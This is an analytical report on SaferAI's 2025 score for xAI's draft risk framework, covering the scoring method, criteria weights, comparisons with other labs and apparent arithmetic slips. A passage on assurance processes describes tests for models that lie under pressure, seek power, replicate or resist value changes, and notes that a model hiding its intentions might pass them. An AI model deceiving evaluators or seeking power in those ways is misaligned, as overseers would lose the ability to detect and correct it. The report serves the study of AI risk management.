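# SaferAI's 2025 rating of xAI's risk management at 18 percent

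## From a score of zero to a draft framework: October 2024 to May 2025

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that rates AI companies on how they say they will manage the risk of catastrophe from their most capable models. These catastrophes include a biological weapon built with an AI model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and an AI system that its developers can no longer control. In October 2024 SaferAI gave a score of zero to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models. xAI then released an eight-page draft of its risk management policy, which SaferAI scored at 18 percent in its second set of ratings, published in July 2025. xAI ranked behind Anthropic (35 percent), OpenAI (33), Meta (22) and Google DeepMind (20).

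### SaferAI and its reasons for rating companies

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which started work in 2023. He had earlier co-founded EffiSciences, a French organisation that runs training courses in responsible AI, and he serves as a technical expert at the standards bodies ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, according to his profile on the OECD's AI site. Much of SaferAI's work is on standards. Manifund, a platform where donors fund charitable projects, lists SaferAI's involvement in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, a US government consortium on AI safety and a G7 task force. SaferAI's head of research, Malcolm Murray, came from the advisory firm Gartner and had more than ten years of experience in risk management, and its head of standards had worked as an engineer in aviation. These backgrounds help explain why SaferAI measures AI companies against the nuclear power and aviation industries.

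Adam Gleave, who gave SaferAI a grant through Manifund, called the organisation a reputable and informed source on AI risk management. He also worried that its inexperienced leaders were expanding it quickly while working on standards, ratings and policy advice all at once.

When the first ratings came out, Campos told *Time* that SaferAI was rating AI companies because governments were not assessing them, and that the ratings would "fill a hole" until they did. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, noted that California's governor had just vetoed a bill to regulate the industry there. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the project, saying that companies should not grade their own homework. Most of SaferAI's money came from the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, and SaferAI told Manifund that it had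 other funders in the AI safety world whom it could not name publicly. Readers who think talk of AI catastrophe is overblown may discount the ratings because of this funding. But SaferAI's December 2025 study of twelve companies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), gives the supporting quotation and reasoning for every score, so readers can check the basis for any score they dispute.

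### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a company's published document saying how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its AI models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The company's core promise is to hold back a model found to have certain dangerous abilities unless specific safeguards are in place. An earlier edition from METR (2025) lists such stopping conditions among the common elements, and adds that nobody has agreed on what an "acceptable level" of risk would be.

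These documents began as voluntary statements, but a California statute, SB-53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

SaferAI set out its own idea of a good framework in February 2025, the same month xAI published its draft. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows its structure from industries where safety has long been a discipline, and divides the work into four parts. A company first identifies the risks, both known ones and ones nobody has thought of yet. It then decides how much risk it will accept and how to measure it (risk analysis and evaluation), puts safeguards in place (risk treatment), and settles who makes decisions and who checks them (risk governance).

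The second part introduces most of the terms. A **risk tolerance** is the most risk a company says it will accept, ideally stated as a severity and a probability. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the figure for AI too, but until that happens, they want each company to set its own. They argue that every company already has a tolerance, whether or not it writes one down. When a company decides that its safeguards are good enough, it accepts the remaining risk, and outsiders can't see how much that is.

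A tolerance is of little use day to day, since nobody can read "1 percent a year" off a model. So the company translates it into two kinds of measurement:

- A **key risk indicator (KRI)** is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is, such as its score on a capability test.
- A **key control indicator (KCI)** is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the number of times a month that users get past a model's refusals.

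The company sets KRI and KCI thresholds in pairs. When a model crosses a KRI threshold, the safeguards must meet the matching KCI threshold. Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical example using Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. If a model solves 60 percent of them (the KRI threshold), the company must protect it to "security level 3" on a published scale of how hard a model is to steal (the KCI threshold). This keeps the chance of some $500 million in economic damage under 1 percent a year (the tolerance). Any two of these values determine the third. Good safeguards against the worst risks are scarce, so in practice a company can most easily vary how capable a model it builds. Campos and colleagues say the company must pause development if it cannot reach the required KCI threshold.

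The safeguards themselves fall into three groups:

- **Containment measures** are information security that keeps a model from being stolen or escaping, for instance isolated storage for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and programmes against insider threats.
- **Deployment measures** are safeguards against misuse of a released model. Training it to refuse dangerous requests is one, and filtering what goes in and what comes out is another.
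- **Assurance processes** are ways of showing that a model is safe even if it might act against its developers' intent. They become necessary once a model is plainly able to do serious harm, because a capability test can no longer show that the danger is absent.

No one could fully meet this standard when SaferAI wrote it. Campos and colleagues concede that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for a large language model, and that existing methods could not rigorously prove that a given KCI threshold kept risk below a given tolerance. One objection is that the numbers would be guesswork. SaferAI replies that the first probability estimates for nuclear reactors were also poor, but that making them forced engineers to publish their methods and let others correct them. This reply is partly convincing, but it also means that a low score on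 SaferAI's scale can reflect how new the field is as well as a company's failings.

### The promise made at Seoul

xAI had promised to publish a safety framework before SaferAI ever rated it. In May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea held a summit on AI in Seoul, where 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), first went online on 21 May. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks of some kind. Campos and colleagues name xAI among the thirteen other signatories, which agreed to produce theirs by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

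The signatories agreed to develop and deploy their models responsibly, and to show how they did so in a published "safety framework focused on severe risks" (quoted in ETO's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They agreed to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of severe and novel dangers, a practice called red teaming. According to the law firm Freshfields, they also pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

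All of this was voluntary, and the text allowed companies to change their approach as the science developed, as long as they told the public what had changed and why. But the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* stated without qualification that developers that had not yet published a framework would do so before the French summit.

### The first ratings

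SaferAI released its first ratings on 2 October 2024, a little over four months after Seoul and about four months before the deadline. Its researchers graded six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. They looked at how each company red-teamed its models, identified ways those models might cause harm, and planned to address those harms. The researchers did no red teaming themselves. *Time* initially reported that they had, but corrected the story the same day.

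Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and the French company Mistral AI "very weak". xAI came last with 0, the lowest possible score.

Campos explained that xAI had published barely anything about risk management, so there was nothing to give credit for. The zero therefore reflected a lack of documents, not an assessment of Grok 2, xAI's competitor to ChatGPT at the time, which might have been better or worse protected than its rivals without affecting the grade. Outsiders can't easily tell a company that has no plan from one that hasn't published its plan, and xAI had told two governments that it would publish by February. These are reasons to grade on published documents, despite the objection that doing so punishes silence and rewards paperwork.

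Campos told Chow he hoped the zero was "transitory", and that xAI would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could update the grade. (By the time it did, SaferAI had replaced the 0-to-5 scale with percentages and a much longer list of questions.)

### The draft and its three-month promise

xAI published its Risk Management Framework (Draft) on 10 February 2025, the opening day of the French summit. It had met the Seoul deadline on the last possible day, and Campos's hope with nearly two months to spare.

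It is less clear that the draft met the substance of the Seoul promise, mainly because of its scope. In the opening paragraph, xAI called it a "first draft iteration" that it expected to apply to "future models not currently in development". This excluded Grok 2 and anything xAI was already building. xAI said that, for simplicity, it would use the name "Grok" for all these future systems. So when it wrote "We train Grok to robustly refuse" requests for help with highly injurious misuse, it was using the present tense for models whose development had not begun. The Seoul text had asked companies to show how they had achieved responsible development. xAI described what it might do later, gave example figures in place of thresholds, and said it would set the real ones in a future version.

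The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors whether AI companies keep their public promises, announced in a press release of 19 February 2025 that most of the sixteen Seoul signatories had not met every part of their commitments. It named xAI, Meta and Mistral AI among them. This test is stricter than checking whether a document exists, since a company could fail it on a single point. The scope of xAI's draft framework alone makes the verdict on xAI easy to understand.

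A second version, dated 20 February, is nearly identical to the first and still calls itself the first draft. The only substantive change loosened a restriction. The earlier version let Grok answer otherwise restricted requests, such as those bearing on weapons of mass destruction, only for vetted and highly trusted users. xAI now added an exception for information that is "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". There is a sensible case for this, since refusing to repeat what any search engine returns protects nobody, but xAI did not say who would judge what counts as easily available, or how.

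Both versions included the sentence "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." That meant 10 May 2025 counting from the first version, or 20 May counting from the second. xAI published no update by either date. The replacement (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the second version. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch's critical review of the replacement, noted that the update had taken six months instead of the promised three and described the draft as never having been implemented.

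The three-month delay mattered because the update was supposed to turn the draft into a policy, and xAI had left the choice of tests and thresholds, on which the rest of the draft depended, to a later version. Through May and for three months afterward, xAI had no published framework that covered any model it had built, or started to build, by February 2025. When SaferAI's researchers began scoring the company in June, they had only the draft to score.

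## How SaferAI changed its method for 2025

SaferAI scored xAI's draft framework with a different method from the one that had given the company a zero in October 2024. For the second ratings, it read fewer documents, checked them against many more criteria, and added a part on how companies govern themselves.

| | October 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents counted | All public documents, including system cards and research papers | The safety framework alone |
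| Scale | 0 to 5 | 0 to 100 percent |
| What SaferAI scored | Risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, risk mitigation | About 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, including governance |
| Top of the scale | "Strong" risk management (any grade above 4) | An exemplary commitment on every criterion |

SaferAI's first method, described in *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, deliberately left out governance. A company's committees and reporting lines influence everything else it does about risk, so grading them separately might count the same strength twice. SaferAI said it would address this problem in its next version, and in 2025 it made governance a quarter of the total score. A company that promises to let outsiders test its safeguards can still gain points twice, under risk treatment and, for external audit, under governance.

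### Why only the framework counts

In 2024 SaferAI gave credit for anything a company had published, including its system cards (also called model cards), which report a model's test results and safeguards. For 2025 it counted only the company's framework, and it gives three reasons for the change. A framework commits a company to a continuing practice, while a system card or research paper may describe something it did once. Companies also publish very different amounts, so counting everything could favour the larger ones. And system cards vary so much in depth, even between models from one company, that researchers would struggle to score them consistently.

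Anthropic is an example of the first problem. In 2022 it published research on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. SaferAI could not tell from Anthropic's framework whether the company still did this. Anthropic got 0 percent on every criterion for open-ended red teaming in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), one of several SaferAI score sheets that the institute published. (The institute is a California nonprofit that released its own, broader ratings of AI companies on the same day as SaferAI.)

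The narrower rule probably helped xAI relative to its competitors. Companies with a large research output could lose credit when SaferAI stopped counting papers, but xAI had published little about risk and so had little credit to lose. The rule also made the ratings a poorer guide to what companies do, because a system card describes tests that a company has run, while a framework is mostly a set of promises.

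### From a textbook to a list of criteria

The criteria come from the risk management paper that Campos and colleagues published in February 2025. Campos and colleagues began with a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson, who found five steps common to most industries: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring. They fitted these steps into their own four parts, which became the four dimensions of the score. They gave governance its own part because AI companies face little regulation and the field is new.

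Much of the content is also based on other sources. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace forward from a fault to its possible consequences and backward from an accident to its possible causes, then estimate how likely each path is. SaferAI adapts this to AI by checking whether a company has written and published such step-by-step accounts, called risk models, for all the dangers it has identified. Other criteria closely follow single sentences in the paper. For instance, Campos and colleagues want developers to promise not to suppress outside testers' findings, and SaferAI made that promise a criterion.

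Each criterion has a checklist. To score well on qualitative risk tolerance, a company must set a tolerance for each area of risk, either by describing a scenario or by giving a figure, such as an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for biological weapons. Two further criteria cover probabilities and fully numerical tolerances.

### How the scoring works

The researchers give each criterion one of seven scores:

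| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0% | The company does not mention the matter |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges the matter and gives almost no detail |
| 25% | It addresses part of the matter, with sparse detail |
| 50% | It has a structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | It gives substantial detail and leaves minor gaps |
| 90% | It gives comprehensive detail and deals with unusual cases |
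| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller near the ends because SaferAI thought that telling nothing from almost nothing takes more precision than separating scores in the middle. (One score in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* is off the scale altogether: OpenAI has 1 percent for a culture in which staff can speak up. If that was meant to be 10, the slip cost OpenAI less than a tenth of a point overall.)

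SaferAI gives a company that writes "we may consider" a safeguard a lower score than one that writes "we will". It thinks a framework should set a company's response before a danger appears, so that staff, regulators and the public can check whether the company followed it.

SaferAI then takes a weighted average of the scores. In July 2025, for example, it scored Anthropic's risk identification in three parts. Known risks counted for 40 percent, and Anthropic averaged 30 on them, with 50 for covering the risks in the literature and 10 for explaining its omissions. Unknown risks counted for 20 percent, and Anthropic scored 0. Risk modelling counted for the remaining 40 percent, and Anthropic scored 41. Its score for risk identification was therefore 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 41, or about 28 percent. Risk identification is one of four equally weighted dimensions, so it contributed about 7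 of Anthropic's 35 points.

Multiplying the weights through gives the criteria very unequal shares of the total. Explaining which risks a company has left out, and why, is worth 5 percent. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short is worth 3.25 percent, according to the weights in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Telling the public about the company's risks is worth about 0.4 percent. SaferAI set these weights by its own view of what matters. It seems odd to value an explanation of omitted risks above a promise to stop, though there is some reason to weight omissions heavily, since a risk that a company leaves off its list may escape every later safeguard.

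Companies can earn credit on some criteria in either of two ways. For containment measures, SaferAI averages how precisely a company defines them (60 percent) and how well it proves that they are sufficient (40 percent). A company with 50 for the first and 25 for the second gets 40. But if it commits to outside verification of the measures and SaferAI scores that commitment at 75, the 75 replaces the 40. This lets a company keep the details of its security private and still earn credit, as long as it allows an independent party to check them.

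When SaferAI later extended the exercise to twelve companies, one researcher did the initial scoring for three dimensions and a second did it for governance. Two more then reviewed every score, checking that the reasoning was sound and that companies with similar text got similar scores. The team covered more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions.

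### Whether the two years can be compared

Multiplied by 20 to give a percentage, Anthropic's 2024 grade of 2.2 out of 5 is 44 percent, nine points above its 2025 score. TIME reported in July 2025 that Meta's earlier score was 14 percent, which would be 0.7 out of 5. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) put Google DeepMind at twice Meta's earlier score, or about 28 percent.

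Since the first method had no governance part, a fairer comparison removes that quarter from the 2025 scores and averages the other three dimensions:

| Company | 2024, converted | 2025 | 2025 without governance (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 35% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind | about 28% | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 24% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |

Adding governance does not explain Anthropic's fall. Governance was Anthropic's strongest area, and without it the company would have dropped by about 13 points instead of nine. For Google DeepMind, governance explains perhaps one point of the eight-point fall. The rest must come from other changes in method, changes in the companies' documents, or both. SaferAI told TIME that its more detailed method accounted for some of the differences. But it also marked Anthropic down because, shortly before releasing its Claude 4 models,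 the company had removed a commitment to have defences against insider threats in place by the time it released models that capable. The published totals do not show how much of the fall came from each cause. Semafor was wrong to write that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" in October 2024.

xAI's rise from 0 to 18 survives this problem better than any other company's change. In October 2024 xAI had no safety framework, so it would have scored zero under the 2025 method too. Both ends of the comparison therefore hold on the newer yardstick, and the rise is a real change in xAI's text.

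The 18-point rise is much harder to interpret. The first few points are easy to earn, since a company that barely mentioned every item on the list would already score 10 percent. The rise also doesn't show that xAI improved faster than Meta, which gained eight points, because Meta's two scores come from different methods. The gap between xAI and Anthropic shrank from 44 points to 17, partly because of xAI's new document and partly because Anthropic scored lower under stricter and narrower rules.

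### The limits SaferAI admits

The most serious limit of rating frameworks is that they are not evidence of what companies do. A company with strong internal controls but a sparse framework will score too low, and one that breaks good promises will score too high. SaferAI cites xAI as an example of broken promises because it released Grok 4 without a model card. In defence of its method, SaferAI says it chose practices that companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Companies may fear that detailed promises will expose them to lawsuits, but SaferAI regards this exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide. This is a good defence of low scores but not of high ones, because without independent audits, as SaferAI accepts, outsiders cannot tell whether a company follows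 its framework.

SaferAI also checks whether a company has made a commitment, but it mostly cannot check the commitment's quality. A company could score well for publishing precise thresholds for dangerous abilities, even if it set them so high that a dangerous model would pass. It could also hire an outside auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to find problems. SaferAI would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work to judge these commitments.

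The scores also depend on judgement. SaferAI concedes that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 percent, and offers the reviews and the published reasoning as a remedy. Its later scores show how large the disagreement can be. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Meta 90 percent and OpenAI 25 percent for their policies on halting development, but in the twelve-company study it gave both 50 percent. SaferAI had not reworded the criterion, and neither company had updated its framework in between. Because the criterion carries 3.25 percent of the total, the change lowered Meta's total by 1.3 points and raised OpenAI's by 0.8. Shifts of that size on two or three criteria could reverse the order of xAI and Google DeepMind, which were two points apart in July.

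SaferAI says it keeps the method fixed so that it can follow companies over time, but it reworded some criteria after July. The July sheet called for a risk tolerance or a danger threshold "for most risks", while the later version calls for one for all risks. Anthropic and OpenAI each fell from 90 to 50 percent on qualitative KRI thresholds, again without a new framework from either company. The stricter wording is the most likely cause, though a harsher reading of the same text would have had the same effect.

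SaferAI calls its criteria an aspirational benchmark and does not claim that any company could score 100 percent today. It wants to measure how far AI companies' risk management is from that of aviation and nuclear power, because regulators and investors may come to rely on AI safety frameworks for the same kind of assurance. SaferAI also calculated what a company would score by adopting the best practice found at any of its competitors, which helps address the possible objection that a scale with an unreachable top makes every company look negligent. That score was 53 percent in 2025, according to the text of SaferAI's ratings site reproduced in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*. xAI's 18 percent was about a third of what it could have scored by copying commitments that other companies had already published.

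## How the draft framework was scored in June and July 2025

SaferAI scored xAI only on the 20 February version of its draft framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reprints the scores SaferAI had given five companies by 24 June 2025 and lists the documents SaferAI counted. The draft is the only document listed for xAI. xAI dated its August framework eight weeks after those scores, so SaferAI could not have credited any of it.

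SaferAI revised its scores continuously, so the June totals differ a little from the ones TIME reported on 17 July:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 28% | 27% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 26% | 34% | 36% | 31% | 31% |
| Risk treatment | 40% | 36% | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| Risk governance | 48% | 38% | 15% | 16% | 23% |
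| **Total, 24 June** | 36% | 34% | 26% | 22% | 19% |
| **Total, 17 July** | 35% | 33% | 22% | 20% | 18% |

All five totals fell in just over three weeks. xAI had published nothing new in that time, so its lost point must reflect a change in SaferAI's scoring. The criterion scores discussed here are from the June total of 19, and a few may have changed before July.

xAI came last of these five companies, but not necessarily last of all. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025), SaferAI's July ratings covered 12 companies.

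The Institute published SaferAI's scores without the reasoning behind them. But the draft is only eight pages long, and it is usually clear which passage a score refers to.

### A tolerance of 100 deaths or $1 billion

xAI did best on risk tolerance, with 57 percent. Meta was next with 24, followed by OpenAI (16), Anthropic (7) and Google DeepMind (3).

The score appears to rest on one sentence, in which xAI wrote that it would focus on requests carrying a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

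SaferAI gave xAI 90 percent for describing a risk tolerance in words, 75 percent for putting it at least partly in numbers, and 50 percent for expressing it fully as a severity and a probability. The average of these three scores counts for 80 percent of the risk tolerance score. The other 20 percent is for how a company arrives at its tolerance, for instance by consulting the public or regulators, and all five companies got 0 for that. xAI's risk tolerance score was therefore about 57 percent.

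The score of 50 was generous. xAI used the 100 deaths and $1 billion to identify requests that needed stronger safeguards, and it never wrote that it would accept any risk below that level. It gave no probability beyond the word "non-trivial". The sentence also leaves out loss of control, one of the draft's two main risk categories. Stelling and colleagues later concluded that no company, including xAI, had expressed its risk tolerance as a severity and a probability. A zero on that criterion would have lowered xAI's total by a little over one point. Even so, it is easier to hold a company to a figure of 100 deaths than to a phrase such as "severe harm".

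### Thresholds that existing models had already passed

xAI also led on numerical KRI thresholds, with 75 percent against 50 for Anthropic, 25 for OpenAI, 10 for Google DeepMind and 0 for Meta. xAI listed six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, each with an example of the highest score it might allow:

| Test | What it covers | Example limit | Score given for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology lab skills | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best models |
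| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | Repairing lab protocols | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in lab protocols | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Cybench | Professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model of 2024 |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

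In the draft, each limit appears as "X%", followed by an example in brackets. SaferAI normally gives tentative language lower scores, so 75 is high for a list of placeholders.

xAI gave a model's score for comparison on four tests, and all four scores were over the example limits. GPT-4, released in 2023, exceeded two of the limits. If the limits applied to a model's raw ability, xAI would have been proposing to hold back models weaker than ones its competitors had already released.

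It is more likely that xAI meant to test Grok with its safeguards switched on. A model that refuses to answer questions about bioweapons will score badly on a test of bioweapons knowledge, however much it knows. xAI wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if Grok stayed within the thresholds, which fits this reading, but it did not explain how it would run the tests. If this reading is right, the draft uses one number both for how dangerous the model is and for how well its safeguards work. SaferAI wants companies to measure these separately, and it gave xAI 0 for numerical KCI thresholds on both containment and deployment. (No company scored above 0 for deployment.)

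According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds when xAI released it in July 2025. Because those thresholds were only examples, xAI had not strictly broken a promise.

### Risk owners, emergencies and outside testers

The draft scored 23 percent on governance, ahead of the frameworks of two larger companies, Google DeepMind (16 percent) and Meta (15 percent). Most of its points came from three short passages.

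SaferAI gave xAI 75 percent for naming people responsible for each risk, while no other company scored above 25 percent. xAI wrote that it intended to designate "risk owners", for instance one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. As far as the draft shows, xAI had not yet appointed anyone.

xAI scored another 75 for its emergency procedures, level with Anthropic. If it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, xAI might take four steps:

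- It would notify law enforcement and cooperate with it.
- If someone was using its systems in the event, it would cut off the accounts involved.
- If leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the chance of a catastrophe, it would shut that system down until it had a more targeted response.
- Afterwards it would review what went wrong, including its own safety culture, and change its practices accordingly.

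xAI received its third score of 75 percent for a culture in which staff can speak up. It promised to let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously and to protect them from retaliation, and it wrote that they could also take concerns about imminent threats to government agencies. Anthropic scored 90 percent on this criterion, and the other three companies scored 1 percent or less.

xAI's highest score outside risk tolerance was 90 percent for sharing test results, again level with Anthropic. This is hard to square with the text. xAI listed benchmark results among the types of information it "may publish", subject to redaction, and wrote that it would share them with "relevant audiences" when it released major new models.

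xAI was firmer about outside testers. It wrote that it "will" have both internal and qualified external red teams attack Grok's safeguards. That sentence probably earned points in several places. SaferAI gave xAI 50 percent for outside verification of its deployment measures, the best score of the five. Because outside verification can replace a lower score for the measures themselves, it lifted xAI from 35 to 50 on deployment measures, level with OpenAI and ahead of Anthropic. xAI also got 50 for letting third parties repeat its tests of safeguards, 50 for external audit, and 25 for letting third parties repeat its capability tests. Together these were worth nearly 3 of xAI's 19 points. An external red team is useful, but it does a different job from an auditor, who checks whether a company follows its own rules.

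### What the draft left out

xAI lost more points for omitting risk modelling than for any other omission. Risk modelling makes up a tenth of the total score, and xAI got 1 percent for it, while Meta got 69, Anthropic 41, OpenAI 36 and Google DeepMind 25. Stelling and colleagues reproduce one of Meta's step-by-step accounts of how harm could happen, in which an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help, finds the sensitive data, gains wider access and steals the data. Meta then lists the abilities a model would need to do this. xAI named tests and example limits without any such account, so a reader cannot tell why the limit on Cybench should be 30 percent rather than 20 or 60.

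In the rest of risk identification, SaferAI gave xAI 25 percent for covering the known risks, the same as Meta and Google DeepMind, and 0 for explaining what it had left out. The draft covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, and loss of control. It does not treat large-scale manipulation as a risk. xAI proposed measuring how much of the company's code Grok writes and possibly publishing the figure, but did not treat this as a risk with a threshold.

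xAI also got 0 for open-ended red teaming, because the red teams in the draft would attack known safeguards and not look for dangers nobody had thought of. This hardly affected its ranking, since OpenAI had 3 percent and everyone else had 0.

The draft framework has only one sentence on containment, which says xAI intended to adopt "appropriate information security standards" good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing Grok. SaferAI gave xAI 10 percent for this goal as a qualitative KCI threshold, but 0 for containment measures because xAI named none for reaching it. The goal also covers only non-state actors, not foreign intelligence services. Meta and Google DeepMind also got 0 for containment measures, and Anthropic and OpenAI got only 25 percent.

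Assurance processes got 3 percent. xAI acknowledged that its plans for evaluating and reducing the risk of losing control were "not yet fully developed". It proposed two kinds of test:

- **MASK** compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when someone pressures it to lie. The example limit was lying less than 50 percent of the time.
- **Utility function tests** would measure what a model cares about, such as gaining power, spreading copies of systems like itself, or keeping its values from being changed. The example limits would rule out a model that tends to prefer outcomes giving it coercive power.

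xAI deserves some credit for putting numbers on loss of control at all. But a model that lies in 49 percent of the pressured cases would pass the first test, and a model good at hiding its intentions might pass both. Assurance processes are supposed to deal with exactly that kind of model.

xAI was similarly vague about when and how it would test its models. It intended to run its tests before public release, but it gave no schedule for repeating them, either as time passed or as it put more computing power into training. SaferAI gave it 0 for evaluation frequency, where Anthropic had 100. It also got 0 for showing that its testers would try as hard as a real attacker to draw out dangerous abilities, and 0 for taking account of improvements after training. These gaps matter because users can make a released model more capable by adding tools or training it further.

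xAI also made no firm commitment to halt development. It got 10 percent for its policy on this, compared with 90 percent for Meta and 50 percent for Anthropic. xAI wrote that Grok must stay within the thresholds, but added that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark. Its example was a model that had high potential for cyberattacks but helped defenders more than attackers. That may well be a good reason to release such a model, but xAI did not say who would decide or what evidence they would need.

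xAI also scored zero on several governance measures, because the draft includes no executive risk officer, management committee on risk, committee advising management, internal audit or board oversight. Only Anthropic scored above zero for a risk officer, and only Meta did for a management committee. For board oversight, OpenAI scored 90, Anthropic 25 and the other three companies 0.

xAI scored zero on 36 of the 66 criteria that the Future of Life Institute listed. Meta had 31 zeros, Google DeepMind 27, OpenAI 16 and Anthropic 14.

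### The total, and a row that does not add up

The four dimensions count equally, so xAI's June total was (5 + 31 + 18 + 23) ÷ 4, or about 19 percent.

One of the figures behind the score of 31, the score for key risk indicators (KRIs), does not follow from the listed weights. SaferAI scored KRIs on thresholds stated in words (45 percent of the KRI score), thresholds stated in numbers (45 percent), and monitoring of changes in the outside world (10 percent). xAI scored 50, 75 and 0 on these criteria. The weighted total is 0.45 × 50 + 0.45 × 75 + 0.1 × 0, or about 56, but the table that the Future of Life Institute printed lists 33.

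The other companies' KRI scores don't match the weights either. Anthropic should have 63 instead of 51, OpenAI 52 instead of 51, Google DeepMind 45 instead of 51, and Meta 24 instead of 33. All three companies that scored 90 for thresholds in words have 51, and both that scored 50 have 33, regardless of their scores for thresholds in numbers, which seem to have been left out of the calculation. The cause is unknown, but could be a spreadsheet error or a rule that SaferAI did not state. xAI's score for assurance processes is also slightly off, at 3 in the table instead of the 4 that the weights give.

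If the KRI row is a mistake, xAI lost more from it than any other company, because numerical thresholds were one of its strengths. With the weights applied as listed, xAI's June total would be about 20.5 percent, and Google DeepMind's would fall slightly to about 21.7. The order of the five companies would stay the same, but xAI would be just over one point behind Google DeepMind. It is not clear whether the July total of 18 has the same problem.

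### Why xAI came last

Risk tolerance makes up less than 9 percent of the total score, so xAI's 57 there added about 5 points. That was more than a quarter of its total, but not enough to make up for its low scores elsewhere.

Google DeepMind is the closest comparison. xAI scored 54 percentage points higher on risk tolerance, which put it 4.7 points ahead in the total. But the same dimension also covers how a company puts its tolerance into practice, through KRIs, KCIs, the reasoning that connects them and the policy on halting. xAI scored 18 percent on that part and Google DeepMind 47, which cancelled out the 4.7-point lead and left both companies with 31 percent for the dimension. In the other dimensions, xAI gained nearly 2 points on Google DeepMind for governance, but lost a little over 1 for treatment and 3 for risk identification.

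Risk identification alone accounts for the seven-point gap between xAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI were further ahead of xAI, and most of their lead came from risk identification, risk treatment and governance.

xAI could have fixed much of this with little effort, at least in theory. If it had matched Meta's score for risk modelling, its total would have risen by almost 7 points to about 26, level with Meta. To earn those points, xAI would have had to describe how the attacks it feared might unfold, explain how it reached those conclusions, and have outsiders check the result.

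## Publication, responses and re-scoring: July 2025 to 2026

SaferAI published its second set of ratings on 17 July 2025, the same day the Future of Life Institute released its broader index of AI companies. TIME covered both and led with their verdict that the companies' risk management was "unacceptable" and that the companies had made few commitments in many areas of safety. It reported SaferAI's five scores and noted that no company scored above "weak". xAI had the lowest score in the article, but TIME also named it and Meta as the companies that had improved most since October 2024.

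Campos told Semafor that at first the companies "weren't even writing down their plans". He said writing them down was a big step, but many were still far from what experts consider adequate. His description fits xAI's draft.

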